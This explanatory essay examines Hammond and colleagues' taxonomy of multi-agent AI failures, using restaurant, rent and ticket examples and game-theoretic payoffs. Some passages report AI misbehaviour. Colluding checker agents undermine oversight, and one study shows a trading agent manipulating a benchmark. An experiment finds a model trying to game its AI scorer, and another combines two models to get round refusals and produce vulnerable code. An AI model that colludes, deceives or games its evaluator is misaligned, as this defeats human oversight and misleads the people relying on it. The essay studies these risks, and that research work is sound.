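Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They note that collusion has no universal definition, but the word generally refers to secretive cooperation at other people's expense. Classic examples also break a law, a rule or an ethical standard. The definition for AI is wider and can cover cooperation that is lawful and that no developer intended.

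It is hard to say whether a simple trading program intends anything, and an agent may learn through trial and error that colluding is profitable, as the pricing software at German petrol stations seems to have done. Lawyers and economists also distinguish explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, where they don't. That distinction may not hold for AI, because two assistants that run on the same model could make matching choices without exchanging messages.

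AI systems can collude without being rivals, unlike traditional colluders, who stand to gain if they stop competing with each other. Suppose a company has one agent write software and another check it for faults. If both agents' only objective is to get the software released, they may cooperate smoothly, even though the company needed the checker to be independent. The authors call such agents "jointly misaligned".

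The definition is so wide that it needs a way to distinguish unwanted cooperation from useful cooperation, but it doesn't provide one. Later works discuss this difficulty. For example, *Institutional AI* (2026), which examines language models that collude in simulated markets, cites a taxonomy by Idowu and colleagues that lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem.

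### Seven risk factors

The agents' incentives show what kind of failure to expect, but an engineer also needs to know the mechanism that produces it. Hammond and colleagues list these mechanisms separately, as seven factors, because the same mechanism can operate under different incentives. For example, private information can stop teammates from finding each other and can also make rivals fight. With some security flaws, the agents' objectives hardly matter. Hammond and colleagues stress that their list is not exhaustive and that the factors can overlap. In his 2023 talk, Hammond named an eighth, issues with training data, which the published report discusses under selection pressures.

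Information asymmetry means that some agents know more than others about something that affects a joint action. Suppose the landlord who would accept £800 now faces a tenant whose limit is either £900 or £1,200, with equal probability. If the landlord's assistant can make only one offer, it can ask for £900 and gain £100 for certain, or ask for £1,200 and gain £400 half the time. Asking for £1,200 has the higher average gain, £200, so the assistant does that and half the time loses a tenant who would have paid £900. When the limit is £900, the tenant's assistant could truthfully say so, but it would have a reason to say the same if the limit were £1,200.

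Neither assistant in this example makes a mistake, so the authors don't expect general progress in AI to solve such problems by default. They see more promise in tools that let agents verify private information or reveal it only on agreed conditions. Differences in knowledge also give agents a motive to deceive each other. In a simulation by Shearer and colleagues (2023), a trading agent that learnt to maximise its profit also learnt to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading others about the state of the market.

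Network effects come from the pattern of connections between agents. Software is easy to copy, communicates quickly and can deal with many kinds of partners, so the authors expect networks to become larger, faster and denser. Errors can build up as agents pass messages along. For example, if three assistants relay a user's preference to eat before eight, the restaurant's agent may receive it as a strict deadline and decline the booking.

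The connections can also change. Assistants may increasingly select other assistants to deal with because they answer faster, so a restaurant that takes bookings only by telephone would lose customers. Many assistants may also run on the same few models, so a single flaw could disrupt many users' plans at once instead of just one user's.

Selection pressures determine which traits agents acquire and keep. Training is one such pressure, and developers and users add others when they replace a disappointing assistant with a better one. The resulting traits depend on which behaviour these pressures reward. Suppose one assistant makes a deal that gains £100 for its user and £100 for the other side, while another gains £60 for its user and nothing for the other side. The first deal is better for both parties. But if a comparison website ranks assistants by how far they beat the other side, the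 second assistant ranks first, and developers will imitate it.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied selection in a repeated social dilemma, a game in which selfish incentives work against the common good. Language models played it over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated around 80 to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60%. These models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to which company's assistant cooperates best today, but they suggest that agents with similar abilities can develop very differently under the same selection pressure.

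Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep adapting to one another. The growing stock of spare reservations in the previous section is a feedback loop, but agents can also repeat the same cycle of choices. Suppose, in the version of the restaurant case where Rita hopes to run into Robert and he hopes to avoid her, that each week her assistant picks the restaurant where Robert ate last week, while his picks the one where Rita didn't. If both start at the sushi restaurant, she stays there the next week and he moves to the pizzeria. In the third week both are at the pizzeria, in the fourth she stays there and he returns to the sushi restaurant, and in the fifth both are back at the sushi restaurant. The cycle then repeats, even though each assistant reacts sensibly to last week's choices.

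This matters for institutions designed for stable behaviour. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Paes Leme and colleagues (2024) show that automated bidders can still fail to settle on bidding their true values. An assistant that learns to negotiate with opponents who are too much alike may also become overconfident when it meets a different kind.

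Problems of commitment and trust can arise when assistants commit too little or too much. A tenant's assistant may refuse to send a deposit before it gets the keys, while the landlord's refuses to release the keys before it gets the deposit. If neither can make a binding promise, the deal may fall through. But assistants that can make binding promises can also make credible threats or incompatible commitments. For example, the landlord's assistant might rule out any rent below £950 while the tenant's rules out any above £850.

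Human supervision might prevent such accidents, but a commitment may be credible only if no human can cancel it. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the danger with Perimeter, an automated Soviet system built to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Supervision can also fail. In 2003 an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

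Emergent agency means that a group has capabilities or goals that none of its members has. A termite colony builds a mound, although it would be odd to say that any single termite aims to build one. The authors attribute a goal to a group only if doing so helps to predict the group's behaviour. Suppose every assistant prefers to arrange meetings with people who have assistants, because that takes fewer messages. An observer might then predict the assistants' behaviour quite well by assuming that, as a group, they aim to exclude people without assistants. Emergent agency is the most speculative of the seven factors. In early 2025 the authors knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

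Multi-agent security concerns the attacks that become possible when many agents interact. For example, several strangers' agents could each ask a user's assistant for one harmless fact, such as the user's street, working hours or holiday dates, and combine the answers to work out when the user's flat will be empty. An assistant is also a new target, because an attacker who controls it can act in the user's name.

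One of the paper's own experiments used a small language model, Llama 2 7B Chat, trained on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to manipulate such models. Its task was to write film reviews that would get the best possible score between 0 and 10. When told that another language model would do the scoring, it attempted manipulation in about 4% of cases and sometimes obtained a score of 1,000. It never tried when told that a human would do the scoring. This is modest evidence, since the rate was low and the model had just been trained on documents that mentioned the technique, but nobody had asked it to manipulate the scorer.

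### How one case can carry several labels

Hammond and colleagues label 13 case studies with the failures and risk factors they illustrate.

| Case | Failure | Risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| Driving rules from two countries | Miscoordination | Information asymmetries, selection pressures |
| Shared resources | Conflict | Selection pressures, commitment and trust |
| Military escalation | Conflict | Destabilising dynamics |
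| German petrol prices | Collusion | Selection pressures, emergent agency |
| Hidden messages between models | Collusion | Multi-agent security |
| Manipulation of financial markets | Conflict | Information asymmetries |
| News articles rewritten by a chain of models | None | Information asymmetries, network effects |
| Attacks that spread between agents | None | Network effects, multi-agent security |
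| Cooperation across generations | Conflict | Selection pressures, commitment and trust |
| 2010 flash crash | None | Network effects, destabilising dynamics |
| Automated deterrence | Conflict | Commitment and trust |
| Safe models combined for a harmful task | None | Emergent agency, multi-agent security |
| Attacks on an overseer | None | Multi-agent security |

Selection pressures, one of the risk factors, appear alongside all three failures, which supports the decision to keep mechanisms separate from incentives. Eight of the 13 cases have two risk factors, but none has more than one failure. The military case has one label of each kind. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models control eight simulated countries, and all five models they tested escalated in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. The case is labelled as conflict because each country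 had its own interests, and as destabilising dynamics because arms races developed as the countries reacted to one another.

Five cases have no failure label. The scheme's risk factors are causes of failure, but they also cover failures that come from incompetence or vulnerability, where agents aren't competently pursuing their objectives. If an attack spreads from one assistant to the next, for example, the result isn't miscoordination, conflict or collusion, so the security label has to describe both what happened and how.

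The boundaries between factors can be unclear even to the people who drew them. Jones and colleagues (2024) combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that is less likely to refuse them. Neither model alone could produce deliberately vulnerable code more than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. The table labels this case as emergent agency, but the report's text appears to give it as an example of mere accumulation, which the report distinguishes from emergence.

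Other researchers have used the scheme with varying care. *Institutional AI* keeps the three failures rooted in incentives separate from the seven factors that cut across them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* mentions the seven factors but has its own list of five ways the risks appear, which includes collusion, cascading failures and coordination failures but not conflict. It counts agents "at cross-purposes" as a coordination failure, whereas Hammond's team would call that conflict if the agents had different objectives.

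### Where the scheme comes from

The closest predecessor is *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by David Manheim. He names five failures: steering a system by accident, failing to coordinate, adversarial misalignment, faking or filtering another agent's inputs, and taking over its goals or hacking it. All five arise when an agent's model of the world doesn't fully account for what other agents do. Hammond and colleagues find this explanation useful for some risk factors but not all. It doesn't fit the landlord's assistant that asks for £1,200, because that assistant knows the odds exactly and a better model of the tenant's behaviour would give it no reason to ask for less.

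Dafoe and colleagues organised their 2020 research agenda around what agents need to cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. These match the four challenges in the cooperation chapter of the 2024 ethics report, so both main taxonomies draw on the same tradition. The 2020 agenda lists collusion, along with exclusion, among the potential downsides of cooperative AI. The ethics chapter has no heading for collusion, whereas the 2025 report makes it one of three main failures.

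Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict is another precursor. It focuses more on promising research than on the risks themselves. Clifton later helped lead the 2025 report's section on conflict, as did Edward Hughes, who worked on the ethics report's cooperation chapter. Iason Gabriel gave guidance on the 2025 report's introduction and its chapter on safety, governance and ethics. The two taxonomies therefore differ more in approach than in who worked on them.

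### Implications for safety, governance and ethics

The main implication for safety research is that testing one agent at a time isn't enough. Individually safe agents may become dangerous in combination, and small faults can add up or occur everywhere at once. Testers usually imagine a malicious human user, so they may overlook attacks by other agents. Collusion is a particular concern because many safety methods depend on agents checking each other, and these methods fail if the checker cooperates with the agent it is supposed to check. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of how well such methods withstand collusion.

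For governance, they first propose more research and tests that involve several agents. Companies may need to test their agents together, and governments could help where commercial secrecy gets in the way. They also want documentation of which systems depend on which others, identifiers for agents, ways to undo agents' actions, and limits on deployment in some areas. More broadly, they think society should find out which of its processes work only because the people using them are few and slow, with restaurant reservations as a small example.

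Courts may find nobody liable for an agent's behaviour if neither its developer nor its user could reasonably have expected the harm. If several agents contributed to the harm, a court must also divide the responsibility. Joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any responsible party, could help with that division, but it doesn't help a victim who can't show that anyone was responsible.

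The authors list six implications for ethics, and here they sort the harms mainly by what happens to people, much as the 2024 report does. The first, pluralistic alignment, concerns an agent that serves several people at once. If Rita and Robert shared an assistant, it would have no rival to negotiate with but would need a fair way to weigh sushi against pizza. Developers already face a form of this choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) showed that the usual method of training a model on many people's feedback amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each alternative a voter ranks below it.

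Agentic inequality means that people with stronger agents, or more of them, can out-negotiate or exploit others. The authors think prices could make this worse. Today's subscriptions often give people access to similar systems, but some newer models perform better when they use more computing power on a task, so a richer user could pay for a better result in each negotiation.

Epistemic destabilisation is damage to people's ability to form sound beliefs. Suppose one agent recommends news articles to a user and another recommends social media posts. Each influences the user's views and then adapts to them, so together they can entrench an opinion faster than either could alone.

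Unfairness can also accumulate when agents don't cooperate. Suppose a restaurant's agent has one window table, a theatre's agent has one front-row seat, and two customers have equal claims to both. If the agents decide separately, the same customer may miss out twice, but by cooperating they could give one customer the table and the other the seat.

Researchers can calculate how privacy losses add up. Under differential privacy, a system with privacy parameter ε guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>. If *k* systems each give this guarantee, the basic combined limit is *e*<sup>*k*ε</sup>. With ε at 0.1, the limit is about 1.1 for one system but about 7.4 for 20. A user whose assistant deals with 20 companies' agents could therefore have weak protection even if every company stayed within its own limit.

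Finally, when many agents contribute to a decision, it becomes less clear who is accountable for it. People in a crowd are less likely to help a stranger because each assumes that someone else will, and agents and the people responsible for them can similarly leave it to each other to act. The authors call for ways to divide credit and blame that would give agents an incentive to reduce the harm they cause together. This is especially hard when the harm comes from the group's behaviour and nobody can trace it to a particular agent.

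## Where does each harm in the ethics reports fall in the three-part scheme?

One way to classify a harm as miscoordination, conflict or collusion has five steps. The first is to identify the agents and the people they act for. The second is to work out whether their objectives are identical, overlapping or opposed, and the third is to decide whether we want these agents to cooperate or compete. The fourth is to compare what happened with what else could have happened, and the fifth is to look for the mechanism among the seven risk factors. Neither taxonomy includes a full mapping to the other, so most of the placements below are interpretations, and some are open to dispute.

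The neighbourhood fireworks example shows how the steps work. Suppose ten neighbours each value a show at £30, and it costs £100, or £10 each if everyone pays. Each neighbour's assistant notices that its user could watch from the street, so none of them buys a ticket and the organiser cancels. The agents are ten assistants with different users. Their objectives overlap, since everyone wants the show but would rather somebody else paid, and we want them to cooperate. Everyone is £20 worse off than if all had paid, so the outcome is off the Pareto frontier and the failure is conflict. The mechanism falls under commitment and trust, because no assistant could promise to pay on condition that the others did.

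The fourth step requires deciding whose losses count. Hammond and colleagues define the frontier by outcomes for the agents, and the goals of an assistant that serves its user well match the user's. The failure labels below therefore depend only on outcomes for the users. The table's fifth column lists losses to third parties, but these can't make an outcome count as a conflict.

A harm fits the scheme cleanly if the steps lead to only one of the three failures, and partially if its label depends on details that the ethics reports don't specify.

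| Harm | Area in the 2024 ethics report | Failure | Risk factors | Who loses | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free riding on a shared good | Collective action problems | Conflict | Commitment and trust | All the users | Clean |
| Rita's and Robert's assistants hide preferences and book different restaurants | Opening case on cooperation | Conflict | Information asymmetries | Both users | Clean |
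| Assistants hold a table at every restaurant | Collective action problems | Conflict, if judged in advance | Selection pressures, commitment and trust | Diners with slower assistants, restaurants | Partial |
| Ticket-buying software | Collective action problems | None for a simple resale, conflict once fans use bots too | Selection pressures | Fans | Partial |
| Commitment race | Commitment | Conflict if commitments clash or the race is costly | Commitment and trust | The slower assistant's user, sometimes both | Partial |
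| Simultaneous bookings crash a service | Collective action problems | Miscoordination or conflict, depending on supply | Network effects, destabilising dynamics | Users and the provider | Partial |
| Disclosure to another user's assistant | Privacy | None | Multi-agent security, if someone extracted the secret | The person whose secret it is | Risk factor only |
| Easier scheduling among assistant users | Equality and inequality | None | Network effects | People without assistants | Risk factor only |
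| Runaway feedback | Runaway processes | None | Network effects, destabilising dynamics | Users and bystanders | Risk factors only |
| Erosion of norms | Collective action problems, institutional responsibilities | None | None | Everyone who relied on the norm | None |
| A weaker assistant in a negotiation | Equality and inequality, access | None | None | The weaker assistant's user | None |

### A table at every restaurant

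Hammond and colleagues use the assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant as an example of a social dilemma, which they place under conflict. They consider it plausible in the near term, though the stakes are very low. The technology is already close. Resy, a booking platform, lets ChatGPT users find US restaurants with a free table, pick a time and confirm the reservation within the conversation. Its integration with Anthropic's Claude can also complete bookings. In ChatGPT the diner still has to enter details and confirm, so holding five tables would take five confirmations. An assistant allowed to confirm by itself would remove that small obstacle.

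Suppose 50 people want to eat out on the same evening in a town with five restaurants. Each restaurant has 20 tables, and each person needs a separate table. A table at any restaurant is worth 10 to a diner, and being able to choose among all five at the last minute is worth 2 more. If each diner's assistant reserves one table, all 50 diners get 10, and half the town's tables stay free.

An assistant that holds a table at each of the five restaurants does better for its user, who gets 12. Up to twelve assistants can do this without harming any other diner, because twelve take 60 tables and leave 40 for the other 38 people. With a thirteenth, the diners need 102 tables, and two people go without dinner. Testing this behaviour on twelve or fewer assistants would therefore not reveal the harm.

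If all 50 assistants try it, the first 20 take all 100 tables and the other 30 diners get none. Before the race, when each assistant has the same chance of being among the first 20, a diner's expected value is

20/50 × 12 + 30/50 × 0 = 4.8.

If a rule limited each person to one table, the same diner would get 10. All 50 people would therefore prefer the rule to the race, so the race is Pareto-worse, and someone judging it in advance would call it a conflict.

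After the race, 20 diners have 12 and 30 have nothing. Switching to one table each would now raise 30 people from 0 to 10 but lower the 20 winners from 12 to 10, because they would lose their choice, so the race is no longer Pareto-worse than the rule. Any other division of the tables would also make at least one winner worse off, since each needs all five tables to keep a free choice. The outcome is therefore on the Pareto frontier, and the label "conflict" no longer applies, although 30 people have missed dinner. Someone who added up the benefits would still object, because the total has fallen from 500 to 240.

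The label therefore depends on whether one judges before or after the outcome is known. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as a kind of outcome, which suggests judging afterwards, but their example fits the definition most clearly beforehand. Judging beforehand seems better for anyone designing a rule, since the diners can still agree on one before they know who will win. It helps less when a diner has already missed out and wants to complain.

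The label also depends on two assumptions in the example. One is that the winners keep their spare tables until nobody else can use them. If they could instead decide at six o'clock and release the other 80 tables, the 30 losers could still eat at eight. The winners would keep their 12 and the losers would get 10, so failing to release the tables would leave the town off the frontier, even in hindsight.

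The other assumption is that all the assistants are equally fast. A diner whose assistant has more than a 5/6 chance of being among the first 20 expects more than 10 from the race, and would oppose the rule of one table each in advance. If a few users have such assistants, the rule never has everyone's support. The harm then looks less like a shared failure and more like some users' advantage over others.

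Some businesses already limit table-holding. According to OpenTable's *No-shows*, the platform stops diners from making a second reservation within two hours of the first, and it deactivates the account of anyone who fails to turn up four times in 12 months. According to Walt Disney World's *Dining Reservations*, a similar two-hour limit is meant to give guests the most choice and availability. But each company can enforce its limit only on its own bookings. Suppose two of the five restaurants use one platform, two use another, and the fifth uses a third, and every platform allows one table per diner. The first 20 assistants take a table on each platform, which fills the fifth restaurant. The next 20 take a table on each of the other two platforms, which fills the other four restaurants. Ten diners still get nothing, compared with 30 without the limits.

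A fee could work across platforms if every restaurant charged it. In an interview with Resy about reservation fraud, Chen, speaking for the restaurant Misipasta, said it had introduced a booking fee of $2.50 per person. The fee was meant to ensure that real people were booking, but a fee can also discourage real people from booking too much. In the town above, the four extra tables are worth 2 in total to a diner, so any fee above 0.5 per table would remove the reason to hold them, provided diners don't get it back when they cancel.

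### Tickets, commitments and crashed websites

Ticket-buying software is a harder case because it can harm fans without wasting anything. Suppose a reseller's bot buys a concert ticket for £50 at the box office and sells it for £110 to a fan who would have paid up to £120. The reseller gains the extra £60 that the fan pays. The seat is filled, and any change in price would help either the fan or the reseller at the other's expense, so this is not a conflict under the definition. If the reseller holds out for £150 and the seat stays empty, there is a conflict, because both would have preferred a sale at £110.

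The fans can also be in conflict with each other. Suppose 1,000 fans want 100 tickets, and each buys a bot for £10 because the others have bots. Each fan still has a one in ten chance of a ticket, but together they have spent £10,000. Every fan would be better off if nobody had bought a bot. Only the companies that sell the bots have gained, and calling this a conflict again depends on leaving them out of the comparison.

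Something similar has happened with restaurant tables. Bloomberg News' *Restaurant Owners Are Fed Up With Reservation-Hoarding Bots* (2023) described Don Angie, a New York restaurant that released its tables on Resy at nine in the morning, a week ahead. Diners rarely found one there, but they could bid for one on a site called Appointment Trader, paying up to $125 just to get in. Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend* quotes a critic of the trade who points out that diners don't spend this money on food, drinks or tips, so the restaurant can lose too, even when every table is full. People ran these bots for profit, so the cases are weak evidence of how ordinary users' assistants will behave, but they show that fast booking software can make an official queue almost useless to people without it.

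The ethics report treats several different situations together as the commitment race. In the case of Rita and Robert, a shared dinner is worth 2 to the friend who gets their favourite food and 1 to the other. If Rita's assistant makes a sushi booking that it can't cancel and Robert's gives way, Rita gets 2 and Robert gets 1. That outcome is on the frontier, so it isn't a failure under the scheme, although the ethics report counts the pressure on Robert as coercion. If both assistants make such bookings in the same second, each for its own user's favourite food, the friends end up apart and both get 0, which is a conflict under the scheme.

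A race can also cause a conflict when the bookings are compatible. Suppose each assistant tries to book before the other, until they are arranging Friday's dinner on Monday, and the loss of flexibility lowers each user's payoff by 0.5. Rita gets 1.5 and Robert 0.5, while a later booking at the same restaurant would have given them 2 and 1. Nobody would notice this loss from the final booking alone, since the friends are at the same table and Rita has her favourite food.

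Hammond and colleagues are not fully consistent about pressure of this kind. They list coercion and extortion as instances of conflict, but a successful threat often produces an outcome on the frontier. If an assistant threatens to reveal a secret and the victim pays £50 to stop it, nobody carries out the threat, and letting the victim keep the money would make the blackmailer worse off. The definition covers blackmail only when something is wasted, such as when someone carries out the threat or spends money on self-protection. Most readers would want the taxonomy to include blackmail, so the list of instances may be a better guide than the definition.

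In Google DeepMind's announcement of the ethics report, Gabriel and colleagues imagine thousands of assistants trying to book the same service at the same time, "potentially crashing the system". They present this as a collective action problem and hope that the assistants would instead coordinate on behalf of both users and service providers. The type of failure depends on whether there is enough of the service for everyone, which they don't specify.

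Suppose 3,000 assistants each try to book one of a clinic's 3,000 equally good appointments, on a website that can handle 1,000 requests a minute. No user gains by being first, and all of them benefit if the website keeps working, which the assistants could ensure by spreading their requests over three minutes. If they all send their requests at nine o'clock and the website crashes, they have miscoordinated. A published timetable would probably be enough to prevent this, because an assistant with a place in the third minute would have no reason to send its request earlier.

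If the clinic has only 500 appointments, an assistant with a place in the third minute will get nothing by waiting, so it has a reason to ignore the timetable, and so do the others. When the website crashes, even the 500 users it could have served lose out, and the harm is one of conflict. The clinic would need a remedy that the assistants can't evade, such as a lottery among everyone who applies before noon. An engineer who saw only the server's logs might have trouble telling the two situations apart, since both produce 3,000 requests in the same second.

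Two risk factors help explain why assistants might cause such crashes more often than people do. People's requests are spread out a little because some people wake up late or get distracted, which assistants don't do. Assistants that run on the same model may also all choose the same moment to apply, even if they are trying to avoid the crowd. Hammond and colleagues discuss the 2010 flash crash and warn about similar synchronisation in financial markets, where programs that follow the same signals may all buy or sell at once. They expect the problem to grow if a few models make the decisions for a vast number of agents.

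### Mechanisms without a failure

Some harms in the ethics reports, such as disclosure, match a risk factor but none of the three failures. When two assistants choose a restaurant for their users, for example, one might reveal that its user's partner has a clinic appointment. The assistants' objectives overlap, and they cooperate as we want them to. They may even find the best possible restaurant for both users. The comparison of outcomes leaves out the partner's loss because the partner isn't a principal in the negotiation.

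A leaked secret also doesn't fit easily under the risk factor of information asymmetries, which is about agents that know too little of what others know. A leak reduces that asymmetry, and some remedies for the asymmetry could make oversharing worse. For example, Hammond and colleagues cite work by DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) on agents that reveal private information only if they have a guarantee that this won't worsen their own outcome. That guarantee would protect the user whose assistant reveals the information, but not necessarily the user's partner.

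Multi-agent security fits when another agent deliberately extracts a secret. The ethics report's privacy chapter mentions attackers who pose as trusted agents to obtain personal data, and Hammond and colleagues discuss agents that extract private information from one another. When an assistant misjudges what it may say, no risk factor describes the mistake well. The judgement is difficult because it depends on the relationships between the people involved. For example, we accept that a friend may tell another friend things about us that would be wrong to tell a stranger. The scheme classifies harms by the agents' goals, which can be the same in both cases.

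Easier scheduling harms people outside the interaction between assistants. Suppose two people ask to meet a user who has one free hour next week. One has an assistant, which agrees on a time with the user's assistant in seconds. The other writes an email and waits for a reply. The hour will probably go to the person with the assistant. The two people with assistants get a meeting they wanted, we want their assistants to cooperate in arranging it, and no other arrangement would have suited both of them better. The harm to the person who wrote the email is therefore not a case of miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

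The mechanism does appear among the network effects, since AI systems may come to deal more with each other than with humans. Hammond and colleagues warn that this could distribute resources or power unequally. In their harmless example, bots meant to improve discussions in an online forum talked among themselves and sidelined the human participants. People can thus lose their place in a conversation without any agent trying to exclude them. The example applies less to meetings, where a human user still chooses whom to see and may overrule the assistant.

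Runaway feedback is easier to classify because Hammond and colleagues gave the 2010 flash crash two risk factors and none of the three failures. This fits the five steps. We want trading programs to compete, so their lack of cooperation isn't a failure, and they didn't cooperate against our wishes. Many of the losses were also other people's gains, since anyone who sold shares at the lowest price sold them to a buyer whose shares soon rose in value.

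A feedback loop can still be part of a conflict. In the town where each assistant reserves more spare tables because the others did so last week, the resulting shortage leaves all the diners worse off than a limit on reservations would have. The shortage is the conflict, and "runaway process" describes how it grew so fast, so a full description of the town needs both terms.

### Harms that match nothing, and the overall pattern

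One concern in the ethics report is that assistants will let users act on self-interest without the norms that usually restrain them. Misipasta is a small example of what happens when a norm weakens. A restaurant that can rely on its customers to book honestly needs few controls. After its trouble with bots, Misipasta added the fee and, as Chen told Resy, began to check IDs at the door. It also stopped letting a guest hold several reservations within a set period. Honest diners now face the fee and the restrictions because of other people's behaviour.

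This kind of loss is hard to express in the three-part scheme because it changes the conditions for later interactions, rather than being the outcome of any one interaction. The closest risk factor is commitment and trust, but there a lack of trust leads to a failure, whereas in the ethics report the loss of trust is itself part of the harm. The report by Hammond and colleagues discusses norms mainly as tools for helping agents coordinate. A designer could choose a norm because it helps assistants avoid clashes and still overlook an existing norm that the assistants are gradually weakening.

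The harm from having a weaker assistant in a negotiation doesn't fit among the failures or the risk factors either. A tenant whose assistant is weaker than the landlord's may pay a higher rent, but that only moves money from tenant to landlord. Hammond and colleagues discuss this agentic inequality separately, with the ethical implications of their scheme.

Of the ethics report's five areas, collective action problems come closest to matching a category in the three-part scheme, nearly always conflict. They fit best when all the users lose, as with the cancelled fireworks, and less well when some users win the race for tables or tickets. Commitment matches conflict only when the assistants' commitments clash or waste something. Runaway processes match only risk factors. Inequality matches a risk factor when assistants prefer to deal with each other, but it matches nothing when one user just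 has a better assistant. Institutional responsibilities concern damage to norms and institutions, which has no equivalent in the scheme.

Miscoordination appears only once in the table, and only if the clinic has enough appointments for everyone. One would expect this, because the assistants serve different people, who seldom want exactly the same thing. Collusion doesn't appear, but the table can't show whether assistants are unlikely to collude, because its rows come from ethics reports, most of which weren't written to identify collusion.

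## Can miscoordination and conflict be told apart when assistants serve different users?

Two users rarely want exactly the same thing, so under the strict definition of miscoordination, nearly every failure of their assistants to cooperate counts as conflict.

In the three-part scheme, Rita and Robert's missed dinner is a conflict. Game theorists, however, call the game behind it, "Bach or Stravinsky", a coordination game, because both players most want to end up in the same place. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), a study of AI agents that share a limited resource, follows this usage in describing an experiment by Akata and colleagues, in which language models played short repeated games with each other and with people. The models did poorly in games that require coordination, such as this one (under its older name, "Battle of the Sexes").

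We can also use the restaurant case to test Hammond and colleagues' allowance for objectives that are only "approximately" the same. Suppose a shared dinner is worth 1 + *d* to the friend who gets their favourite food and 1 to the other, while an evening apart is worth 0 to both. The number *d* measures how much they disagree. If *d* is 0, neither cares which restaurant they choose, and if *d* is 1, the payoffs are the original ones.

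If the assistants can't talk, there is an equilibrium in which each picks its own user's favourite with probability (1 + *d*)/(2 + *d*). The friends then miss each other 50% of the time when *d* is 0, 50.1% when it is 0.1, 56% when it is 1, and 83% when it is 9. Because the rate rises gradually, assistants whose users disagree slightly fail about as often as those whose users agree, and for the same reason. The allowance therefore seems sensible.

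The size of *d* matters more when an assistant considers insisting on its user's favourite. If it gives way, its user gets 1. If it insists, its user gets 1 + *d* when the other assistant gives way and 0 when it doesn't. Insisting therefore does better on average only if the probability that the other assistant gives way is above 1/(1 + *d*). That threshold is 95% when *d* is 0.05, 50% when *d* is 1, and 10% when *d* is 9. One could keep the word "miscoordination" for cases where insisting does better only if the other assistant is almost certain to give way, though the exact cut-off would still be a convention. This would include two self-driving cars trying to avoid a collision, but not a landlord and a tenant who each want most of the same £200.

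### Remedies on each side of the line

The distinction is most useful if it helps us choose how to repair a failure. For miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues suggest better communication, shared conventions, and agents that predict each other better. For conflict, they suggest incentives, trust, governance, cooperative dispositions, and principles for choosing among several equilibria.

The restaurant case needs something from both lists. An announcement or a shared coin flip would get the friends to the same restaurant without enforcement, because neither assistant would then gain by going elsewhere. But talking doesn't settle who gets to announce first, or whether to flip a coin at all.

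Talk alone achieves less in the neighbourhood fireworks case. Ten assistants can all promise to buy tickets, but each would still save its user £10 by breaking the promise, provided the show went ahead, so the neighbours need incentives or binding commitments. Both cases are conflicts under the strict definition, so anyone choosing a remedy also needs to ask whether anyone would gain by breaking an agreement.

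Assistants can also fail because they have different ideas of fairness. Suppose the sushi dinner is worth 4 to Rita and 1 to Robert, while the pizza dinner is worth 2 to each. An assistant that aims for the highest total chooses sushi, and one that aims for equal shares chooses pizza. If Rita's and Robert's assistants differ in this way, the friends end up at different restaurants even though neither assistant is selfish. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and Dafoe, 2021) showed that learning algorithms that usually produce cooperation can fail in such cases, where several outcomes are on the Pareto frontier and the agents prefer different ones.

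They then built agents that could follow different norms in different circumstances, and these cooperated significantly more often. Some failures remained because of a trade-off between reaching agreement and avoiding exploitation. An assistant that accepts every norm the other side proposes will always reach a deal, but the other side can exploit it by proposing whichever norm benefits it most. An assistant that accepts only a few norms is harder to exploit but will sometimes meet another that accepts none of them. Hammond and colleagues similarly observe that a common language may be enough to settle an arbitrary convention, whereas agents with mixed motives also have to judge which solutions the others will accept.

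Another remedy on their list applies when agents are very similar, for instance because they run on the same model. An assistant that expects its counterpart to make the same choice might therefore cooperate. This could save the fireworks, since ten identical assistants would all pay or all refuse. It doesn't help Rita and Robert, because they end up apart whenever their assistants make the same choice. If both assistants insist, each friend goes to their own favourite restaurant, and if both give way, each goes to the other's.

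### The commitment race

The first assistant to make a credible announcement gets its way, so users have a reason to want one that commits early. In *Cooperation*, chapter 14 of the ethics report, Hughes, Keeling and colleagues (2024) expect the assistants that commit "the fastest" and "the hardest" to serve their users best. The game of chicken shows why, and what goes wrong when everybody has such an assistant.

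*Elements of Game Theory* (2015) gives typical payoffs for the game of chicken: 3 each if both drivers swerve, 4 for the driver who keeps going and 2 for the one who swerves, and 1 each if they crash. Suppose Rita and Robert have hired a car together for Saturday. If both their assistants give way, the friends split the day and get 3 each. If only one assistant insists on having the car all day, its user gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both insist, the hire firm gives the car to someone else, and each friend gets 1.

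An assistant does better by insisting if the other gives way (4 instead of 3) and by giving way if the other insists (2 instead of 1). If neither can commit in advance, one equilibrium is for each to insist half the time. The friends then lose the car in a quarter of cases and average 2.5 each.

Suppose a company sells an assistant that can make a demand and destroy its ability to withdraw it. Against an ordinary assistant, it always gets 4 for its user and leaves 2 for the other user. If both friends buy one, the faster assistant usually wins, so each friend is equally likely to get 4 or 2. But sometimes both assistants bind themselves before either has heard from the other, and each friend gets 1. If this happens with probability *t*, each friend's average payoff is 3(1 − *t*) + *t*, or 3 − 2*t*. In the table, Rita's payoff comes first.

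| | Robert has an ordinary assistant | Robert has a committing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rita has an ordinary assistant | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 4 |
| Rita has a committing assistant | 4, 2 | 3 − 2*t*, 3 − 2*t* |

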